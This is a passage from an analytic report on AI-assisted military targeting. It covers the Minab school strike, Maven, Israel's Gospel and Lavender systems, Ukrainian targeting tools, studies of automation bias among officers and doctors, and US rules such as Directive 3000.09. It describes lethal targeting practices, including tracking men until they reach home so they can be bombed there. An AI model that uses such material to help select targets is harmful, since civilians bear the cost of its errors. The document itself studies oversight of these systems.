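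AI may also have contributed by making so many strikes possible on the first day. The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise the targets, and the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Without Maven, planners might have had to choose fewer targets, which might or might not have included Minab. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. This suggests that the false label came before the AI, but it doesn't show that a smaller campaign would have included the building.

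The evidence for over-reliance on AI is credible but incomplete. It comes second-hand from officials describing an unpublished inquiry, and nobody has explained which staff relied on which function. The evidence for outdated data is much stronger, because satellite images and several separate reports support it.

### Venezuela, Iraq and Syria

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Albergotti mentions reports that they used Claude, and NOTUS lists Venezuela among the large operations in which the Pentagon used AI systems. Neither source describes what the model did. Claude might have summarised intelligence about Maduro's movements or helped with logistics, but no public evidence shows that it was responsible for the capture or for any death.

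There is a better source for the American air strikes of 2 February 2024, which hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg on the record that image-recognition software had helped find targets for the strikes and that people had checked its suggestions. She also said that in exercises, software that recommended the order of attack or the best weapon had often done worse than people.

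Iraq's government said the strikes on its territory killed 16 people, including civilians. Moore's account does not connect the software to any of those deaths. It shows that the military was using AI to help find real targets two years before the war with Iran, but it does not list the targets the software found or state how many mistakes the software made.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Gospel and Lavender are probably the most widely discussed targeting systems of recent wars, and neither is a language model. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that resemble known targets, and a human analyst decides whether to pass on its recommendations. Lavender is a database that links people to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Its exact method is not public. The main risk with such systems is a wrong match, rather than an invented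 document or a lost caveat. A building or a man may resemble a target in the data without being one.

Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until 2023, said that the division using the Gospel had produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, and that Israel attacked half of them. Before that, analysts had produced about 50 targets in Gaza in a year. By another count, about 200 of the roughly 1,500 targets struck in that war came from the Gospel. That is hard to reconcile with Kochavi's rate, which would have led to about 550 attacks over the war's 11 days. He may have been counting all the division's targets, including those that people found without the software.

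The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington group that supports close military ties with Israel, reviewed the 2021 war and found that the system's training data included examples of targets but lacked examples of things that were not targets. Analysts had thrown away that intelligence because they judged it irrelevant. A program trained this way might treat trucks outside a building as a sign of a rocket store, even though bakeries have trucks outside too. The group hoped that Israel had since fixed the problem.

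+972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published the main account of Lavender in April 2024 and shared their material with The Guardian. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The army approved its wide use after a check of a sample found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent 20 seconds reviewing each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to +972, this review was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man.

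If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 men were wrongly included. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A man with a loose connection to Hamas might have passed the check even if the laws of war did not allow Israel to attack him.

The officers also said that commanders chose to allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. They said the army often chose to bomb such men at home, with unguided bombs, because they were easier to find there. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the men until they arrived home.

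The IDF denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that IDF procedures required a separate assessment of civilian harm for each target. Part of this dispute is about what to call the software. An analyst with an hour to investigate can use a list of suspects as a starting point, but an analyst with 20 seconds is mostly accepting or rejecting the names on it.

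In its reply, the IDF described its rules for independent examinations by analysts, while the officers described what they say happened in practice. Evidence that the rules existed does not show that analysts followed them, so it does not disprove the officers' account. Six people agreeing is better evidence than one, but outsiders cannot tell how typical the six were. Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, and NPR reported that outsiders did not know how many had come from the Gospel.

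### Faster decisions in Ukraine

Ukraine has used software to reduce the delay between seeing a target and firing at it. One Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, receives a target's location and helps assign a suitable gun nearby, much as a taxi app assigns a car. News reports have credited it with cutting the delay from about 20 minutes to one or two. Most of this gain comes from sharing data and matching guns to targets, neither of which requires software that can recognize a tank.

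Image recognition helps militaries find enemy equipment. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that its Avengers system was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Without a false-alarm rate, this figure shows how many detections the system made but not how accurate they were, and it may count the same vehicle several times.

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, is more cautious. He told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data published in 2024, which put Maven's accuracy below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. This figure is as dated as the 60% one, but camouflage and fog still make recognition harder. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian developer treats Minab as an example of a danger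 that people in the field already knew about.

The benefit of AI-assisted targeting is easier to believe in Ukraine than in most other cases, because a gun crew that fires sooner is more likely to hit a vehicle before it moves. Targets in open country also tend to be military equipment rather than buildings with unknown people inside. Results from Ukraine are therefore a weak guide to using AI against targets in a city.

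### The case that AI can protect civilians

Attackers sometimes kill civilians because they do not know civilians are there, and software could help them find out. It could compare every target with new satellite images, maps, school directories and hospital lists, which no team of analysts could do for thousands of targets in a few days. It could also estimate how many people remain in an area, so a commander could wait until they leave.

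The Minab strike is probably the best example for this argument. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti notes, so a simple automated search might have found it too. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag similar problems for a person to review. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets for inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed, according to a source cited by Hindustan Times.

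Such a check need not take much staff time. In a hypothetical case, software compares 3,000 targets with public maps and flags 10% of them for an analyst to review. At half an hour per file, the 300 reviews would take 150 hours, or less than one working day for 20 people. The work would be worthwhile if it found one school, even if most of the flags were false alarms.

A flag does not help if commanders can ignore it. An analyst had noticed the changes at Minab in 2019, and CNN's sources say the software already included alerts about old intelligence. Better detection would have helped most if the system had also kept each flagged target off the strike list until somebody resolved the problem. An enemy could abuse such a rule by listing its bases as schools, so a listing should trigger a review rather than automatically remove the target.

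Israel has also used AI to estimate the number of civilians in an area. An unnamed senior military source told The Guardian that an algorithm estimated how many had left and displayed the result in green, yellow or red. The source called the measurement very accurate. Richard Moyes, who heads the campaign group Article 36, replied that the widespread flattening of an urban area with heavy explosives did not fit claims of precision. Even an accurate count protects people only if the commander waits when the number is high. A commander who has permission to kill 20 civilians can use the same count to confirm that a strike is within that limit.

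Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although a single crash can turn the public against them. The comparison is a useful warning against judging a technology by one disaster. But researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers because they know roughly how many miles each drives and how many crashes each has. No armed force is known to have published comparable figures. The claim that AI reduces civilian harm is plausible, but so far it rests mainly on mistakes that software could have caught.

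### Why the causes are hard to separate

Several failures often have to happen together before a strike kills the wrong people. At Minab, a corrected label, a link between two databases, a commander who heeded the alerts or another week of review might each have saved the school, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the deaths AI caused. Investigators can ask whether the school would have survived if staff had not relied on Maven, but the answer depends on what the staff would have done instead.

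Permissive targeting rules can lead to civilian deaths even when the software makes no mistake. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, and the software has correctly identified the intended target in 90 of them. Each strike also kills five civilians. The 90 correct strikes kill 450 civilians, and the ten wrong ones kill 60, including the ten men misidentified as militants. If engineers removed every error and the army cancelled those ten strikes, civilian deaths would fall from 510 to 450, or about 12%. A rule that forbade strikes likely to kill five bystanders could have prevented nearly all 510 deaths. Outsiders who see only the death toll cannot tell how many deaths resulted from software errors and how many from the permissive rule.

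A mistake caused by haste can also look like an AI error. A tired analyst who approves a bad target after 20 seconds might have caught the mistake in ten minutes with the same software. The pressure to hurry may have come from faster software, or from commanders who demanded more targets and bought software to keep up. In both cases, the file may show only a name, an approval and a time.

Reporters and officials also cause confusion by using "AI" to mean different things. It may mean Claude, an image-recognition model or the whole of Maven, much of which is a shared map and database. If an old entry in that database leads to a strike, one official may call it an AI failure and another a data failure, even though they agree about what happened.

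Most of the people who explain these events have a stake in how they are judged. Palantir sells the software, commanders are responsible for the decisions, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon when the Iran war began. This is a reason to prefer records made before the strike, such as the 2019 note, over later explanations, though those explanations may still be true.

The public record probably omits successes as well as mistakes. A strike that kills children leaves wreckage, witnesses and photographs, but if software warns a planner about a school and the planner removes it from the target list, the only evidence is a change in a classified file.

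## Does human approval of each strike keep people in control?

The American military usually answers worries about AI in targeting by saying that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Cooper said so during the war with Iran, and a Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no fixed definition.

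In September 2026, witnesses questioned this answer at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US Congress. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. The Pentagon's statement identifies who is responsible for a bad strike, but it doesn't show that this person had a real chance to prevent it.

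The commission opened the hearing with a case from Iraq in 2004, when two young men were firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison probably had only seconds, but he could see the man's face, whereas an officer approving a target from a headquarters usually sees only what the system displays.

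### Automation bias in military experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should raise doubt. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An officer who approves a strike on the clinic because the software labeled it a rocket store makes an error of commission. Staff who expect Maven to flag old intelligence, as some at Central Command reportedly did, risk errors of omission. People can also reject good advice because it came from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

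Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

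People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background seems to make people more willing to follow AI advice. Because some of the advice was right, these figures measure how much it influenced people rather than how often it misled them.

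*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Both groups took the same test. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were about 8% and 18%.

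The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably too high. The paper counts 516 trials for cadets, roughly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. If it includes all of those rounds, it counts cadets as rejecting the advice even when they were already right, the algorithm agreed and they kept their answer.

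The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets differ from other young people in many ways. Students identifying aircraft for bonus course points are also in a very different situation from officers choosing targets. In addition, the study's design could not detect errors of omission.

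*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), they say participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. They found no automation bias, but they warn that this is a single study.

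A reviewer can distrust software without being good at spotting its mistakes. One who rejects one in ten recommendations at random is more sceptical than one who approves them all, but still approves about 90% of the bad ones. Similarly, extra detail that leads reviewers to approve more strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes are justified.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In two simulations, people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians on uncertain visual evidence and decide whether to kill. They reversed their decisions when a robot adviser disagreed, even though it disagreed at random.

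The results may conflict partly because the studies tested different kinds of people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Five of the other nine used paid online workers who knew little about the task and had little stake in it. Targeting officers know their work well and have a large stake in it, so they may be less prone to automation bias than the online workers.

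### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments show that experts can still make serious errors when an AI's suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

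*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. The doctors diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

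The trial had no group working without AI, so some of this gap may have arisen because doctors lacked good advice on three patients, rather than because they followed bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so although it shows that a 20-hour course was not enough, the doctors might have done even worse without it.

A targeting officer may be in a harder position than these doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to software more when its answers are harder to check. A doctor can look up a symptom in a textbook, but an officer can't look up which building a caller meant.

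### Patriot and Aegis crews

American military crews have supervised automated weapons for decades. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can either fire automatically or wait for a person to decide. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services prepared their crews.

Patriot missile units had three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Breaking Defense reports that two of the 11 Patriot launches shot down allied aircraft. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the target, and the operator confirmed one that the system had misidentified. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training consisted of rote drills. John Hawley, an Army psychologist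 with 35 years' experience with Patriot, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, and a training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one while they were fighting Iranian ships.

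Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's rules and training can push its crews towards trusting either the machine or themselves, and that both approaches carry risks. That is a reasonable reading, but it rests on two case histories rather than a controlled test. The accidents happened 15 years apart in different kinds of fighting, and nobody knows how many wrong shots each approach prevented. The Navy manual dates from 1991, so it may reflect lessons from the Vincennes accident rather than what the crew had learned before it. The Patriot cases are more direct evidence on human approval, because in some of them a person had the final say and the wrong shot still went ahead.

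### Loss of skill and reduced cross-checking

People who rely on software may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. Four colonoscopy centres in Poland began using AI routinely at the end of 2021. When working without AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the change and 22.4% afterwards, according to Scimex. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that this comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed over those months.

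The evidence for a short-term effect is stronger. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading tasks. Participants who had AI help and then lost it performed worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. The help was brief, so these experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

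Reliable automation also gives people less practice with difficult cases. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 shut off after ice disrupted the speed readings, and the crew stalled the aircraft and crashed. Later analysts worried that pilots had become too dependent on automated systems. A targeting analyst who only corrects drafts could similarly lose the ability to build a file from scratch. In one experiment, unrestricted AI help harmed high-school students' later performance, but a tutoring program that guided them through problems avoided most of that harm. A headquarters could try to preserve analysts' skills by having them assemble some files by hand.

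Skilled people may also stop checking. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that often stopped with obscure error messages and prompted operators to press P to proceed. They pressed it dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

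Adding reviewers does not help much if they all read the same summary. Suppose three people each catch 80% of bad target nominations. If they work independently from the original sources, only 0.8% of bad nominations get past all three. But if all three read one summary that omits a clinic, they will probably all approve the strike. They also cannot check an option the software never showed them, a problem Talbert (2026) describes in *The Triage Trap*.

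### How much time each nomination gets

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers on a 12-hour shift and receives 1,000 target nominations. Together, the reviewers have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 person-minutes per nomination. The table shows the effect of higher volumes.

| Nominations per shift | Minutes each, one reviewer per nomination | Minutes each, two reviewers per nomination |
|---|---|---|
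| 1,000 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 4,000 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

These figures leave out time spent on meals, briefings and waiting for files to open. If that takes up a quarter of the shift, the 14.4 minutes fall to 10.8. That is still far more than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

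Suppose a proper check of the invented building takes 15 minutes: three to compare the images, four to listen to the intercepted call, three to check the map and the no-strike list, and five to search for newer reports about the address. At 1,000 nominations, a reviewer working alone almost has time for all of this. At 2,000, the reviewer has to skip about half of the check. The search for newer reports is an obvious step to skip because it usually finds nothing, but it is also the step most likely to turn up the council notice about the clinic.

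The headquarters could keep the original time for each nomination by doubling its reviewers to 40. It could also divide the time unevenly. If reviewers spend two minutes on each of 1,600 routine nominations, they have 28 minutes for each of the other 400. This is sensible if somebody can tell which nominations are routine. The school in Minab had probably been on American target lists for years, so it could easily have been classed as routine.

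### What real judgement would need

The hearing witnesses, researchers and legislators have proposed several conditions that would make approval more than a formality. Most of the evidence on whether these conditions work comes from fields other than targeting.

Reviewers need evidence that does not depend on the software they are checking. In July, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported on a bipartisan House bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it became law. This fits research cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify a system's output independently. But a non-AI source can still be wrong. People created the false label at Minab, and an old database entry of that kind might satisfy the rule. The check would be stronger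 if the source also had to be recent.

Reviewers can also give an independent view by reaching their own conclusion before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test did this, so the test may underestimate automation bias in systems like Maven, where the yellow box appears before the analyst has formed an opinion.

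Reviewers also need to see the sources behind a recommendation and how uncertain it is. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that well-designed interfaces could partly address automation bias, and a randomised trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, offers some support. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, which gave planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw a figure for its general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. In a targeting cell, however, three models given the same outdated file might all score a wrong recommendation highly, which would give it a green rating.

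Written explanations are less dependable because they can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. But *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the relevant ten seconds of an intercepted call makes checking easy, but a fluent paragraph about why the call matters adds to what the reviewer has to check.

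Mysyshyn wants tests of these systems to include realistic time pressure. The evidence that time pressure worsens automation bias is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, suggests that the effect may depend on the task. More time therefore does not guarantee a better review, but a reviewer who has only two minutes cannot hear all of a four-minute recording.

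Authority to refuse is harder to study, because people who take a survey about aircraft have no commander waiting for their answer. Mysyshyn also wants testers to check whether operators can interrupt a system, but an operator with a working stop button may still be afraid to press it. The nearest evidence is an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If approving a strike takes one click and refusing it takes a memo and an argument with a superior officer, reviewers will probably refuse too rarely.

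Training has the widest support. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the commission that people who work with targeting systems need specialised training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users. The cadets' results suggest that training might help, but the Pakistani trial shows that trained people can still follow bad advice. Short courses may carry a risk, because people with a moderate background in AI were more influenced by it in Horowitz and Kahn's survey than those with almost none. However, the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

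Finally, reviewers should record their reasons so others can learn from a bad decision. Chapa stressed that investigators must be able to audit a system's decisions, though he said this may be difficult with complex AI. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved.

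There is little direct evidence that such records prevent bad strikes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. A reviewer who has to write down a reason might therefore look more carefully, but might also learn to paste in the same sentence each time. Somebody also has to read the records, and in May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform.

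### The reply from supporters

People approved weak target nominations under pressure long before AI, and the Vincennes crew mistakenly rejected correct information from their computer. Removing the software could therefore also lead to deaths. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were far more likely to reach the right decision with correct AI support but less likely to reach it with incorrect support than with none.

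Good software can also make checking easier. Feldstein told the commission that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. An interface could put old and new pictures of a site side by side and mark the changes, so a reviewer could see a problem in seconds. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that AI can turn messy data into better tools for human decision makers, but warns that the same systems encourage people to hand over too much of the judgement.

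Drew Cukor's estimate that analysts used to spend only 3% of their time on analysis lends this reply some support. By that estimate, an hour of manual work on a target included 1.8 minutes of analysis. If software gathers all the data, a reviewer with 14.4 minutes has eight times as long to think about the target. The reviewer keeps that advantage only if commanders limit the number of nominations. With 8,000 nominations per shift, the same 20 people would again have 1.8 minutes for each target.

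## Who sets the limits in the United States?

Reviewers cannot cap the number of target nominations, so someone with more authority has to. The Pentagon writes its own policies on weapons and targeting, Congress can pass laws that bind the Pentagon, and the companies that supply AI models can restrict their use by contract. Most of the limits they have written or proposed concern weapons that attack without a person's approval, and fewer apply to software that recommends a building as a target to an officer, who then approves the strike.

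### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons have a supervisor who can stop an attack, but they still count as autonomous because they can begin one without an operator's approval.

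Designers of both kinds must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. This makes some sense, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while staff planning a strike may have days to examine a building. A rule strict enough for the planners could leave the ship defenceless. But the vagueness also makes it very hard to show that anyone has broken the standard. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a target and an officer who spent 20 minutes could both call their judgment appropriate.

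A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The published text does not require this. It sets out how senior officials can approve weapons that choose and attack targets without further human involvement.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins. Before troops can use it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. They must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing has covered realistic conditions and possible enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The weapon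 may need a new review if engineers later make substantial changes to its algorithms or commanders want to use it against very different targets.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode seem to fit this second category. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review if one of the reviewing officials asks. This waiver does not cover the human-judgment standard or the general testing rules. But the directive is Pentagon policy, not law, and the board that Hegseth created in January can waive any requirement not set by statute.

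The line between the two categories can blur in combat. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. An operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Just Security also criticizes the Pentagon for not making clear how narrow a target group must be. The directive is a little clearer than this criticism suggests, because it rules out general classes of target and even a particular model of tank as target groups, but it does not settle the case of the scattered formation.

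A weapon's category depends on how it is used, not on its technical ability. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can find and track targets by itself and could plausibly count as autonomous. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether it attacks. Commanders could therefore move a weapon like this from one category to the other by changing how they use it, with little or no new engineering.

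### Whether the directive covers targeting advice

The directive probably does not cover software that gives advice in a headquarters, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Maven, for example, shows a map, ranks the available weapons and passes on orders, but separate artillery or aircraft do the firing.

There is a reasonable argument that Maven is a semi-autonomous weapon system under the directive. The directive's definition includes systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise selected targets, which is close to a description of Maven. The directive also takes its meaning of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's general dictionary, so a lawyer could argue that software which sends coordinates and firing orders to artillery units is part of the system that fires. The argument's weakness is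 that the definition starts with a weapon system and then lists what its software may do, so a program that does those things is not necessarily a weapon. Just Security considers it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall.

The table shows how much depends on the answer.

| Duty under the directive | Autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon | Headquarters software outside any weapon system |
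|---|---|---|---|
| Design that allows appropriate human judgment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realistic testing against an enemy who adapts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certified training for operators | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Senior review before development and before use | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |

If Maven counted as part of a weapon system, the Pentagon would have to test it, train its operators and conduct a legal review. Maven would still not need a senior review, because a person selects the target.

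Suppose engineers install the same ranking program in an armed drone and on a headquarters server. All the duties in the middle column apply to the program in the drone because it is part of a weapon. The directive requires none of them for the program on the server, even though officers may use its ranking to send aircraft against 40 buildings, while the drone might attack only one.

Other rules still apply to the server. The laws of war bind the commander whatever the software does. In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for AI, worded to cover its AI capabilities in general. One principle calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. That is a demanding standard for a chatbot that officers use for both maintenance summaries and target rankings. But the principles have no approval process like the one for autonomous weapons, so a busy headquarters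 could easily neglect them.

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack, deals with targeting advice more directly. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the new text, and NDTV carries its report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not provide.

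The Pentagon replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the reply describes current AI use while the chapter is about the future. Bloomberg calls the document the most explicit sign so far of a focus on removing humans from life-and-death decisions, but the passages it quotes do not fully support that description. Outsiders cannot easily judge the description because the latest public version of the document dates from 2018.

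### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum telling the executive branch to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfighting. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. By early December, no new version appeared to have been published. The 2023 text is therefore still the only public guide, and it is not publicly known whether the update will cover decision support.

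Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, and had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS. He worries that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft-identification experiment described earlier, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He is less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons and says he and his colleagues drafted the current text to adapt to new technology.

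Horowitz's reassurance is more convincing for weapons than for software that gives advice, because a military that wants reliable advice may not know that it is getting bad advice. If a drone turns on its own side, the troops nearby will complain, and the service that bought it will want it fixed. But when software recommends the wrong building, the strike may look like a success in the records for years.

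Just Security says the new version should explain how AI agents fit into the kill chain, and notes that in Iran AI was already advising on steps before and after anyone fired a weapon. The simplest change would be to extend the rules on testing, training and legal review to any software that recommends targets. It is hard to decide where to stop, because a scheduling algorithm and a squadron's table of pilot qualifications also affect a strike. If the Pentagon applied the weapons rules to every program that might influence an attack, it would have to test much of its office software to the standard for weapons. It could limit the rules to software that names, describes or ranks possible targets for an officer. They would then cover a program that leaves the clinic out of its summary of a target, but not the stock list for the squadron's spare tyres.

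### The Senate committee's text

Congress can set limits in law, which the Pentagon cannot waive unless the law allows it. On 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft broadly supports the Pentagon's adoption of AI and autonomous weapons but attaches conditions. Most of its provisions on these subjects follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft.

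According to NOTUS, one provision would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This condition would apply whether or not a weapon is autonomous, so it would cover an officer who uses Maven or a chatbot to prepare a strike. But the senators took the phrase from the directive without explaining in detail what that judgment would look like in practice, so a commander who approved a thousand targets in a day could still claim to have met the condition.

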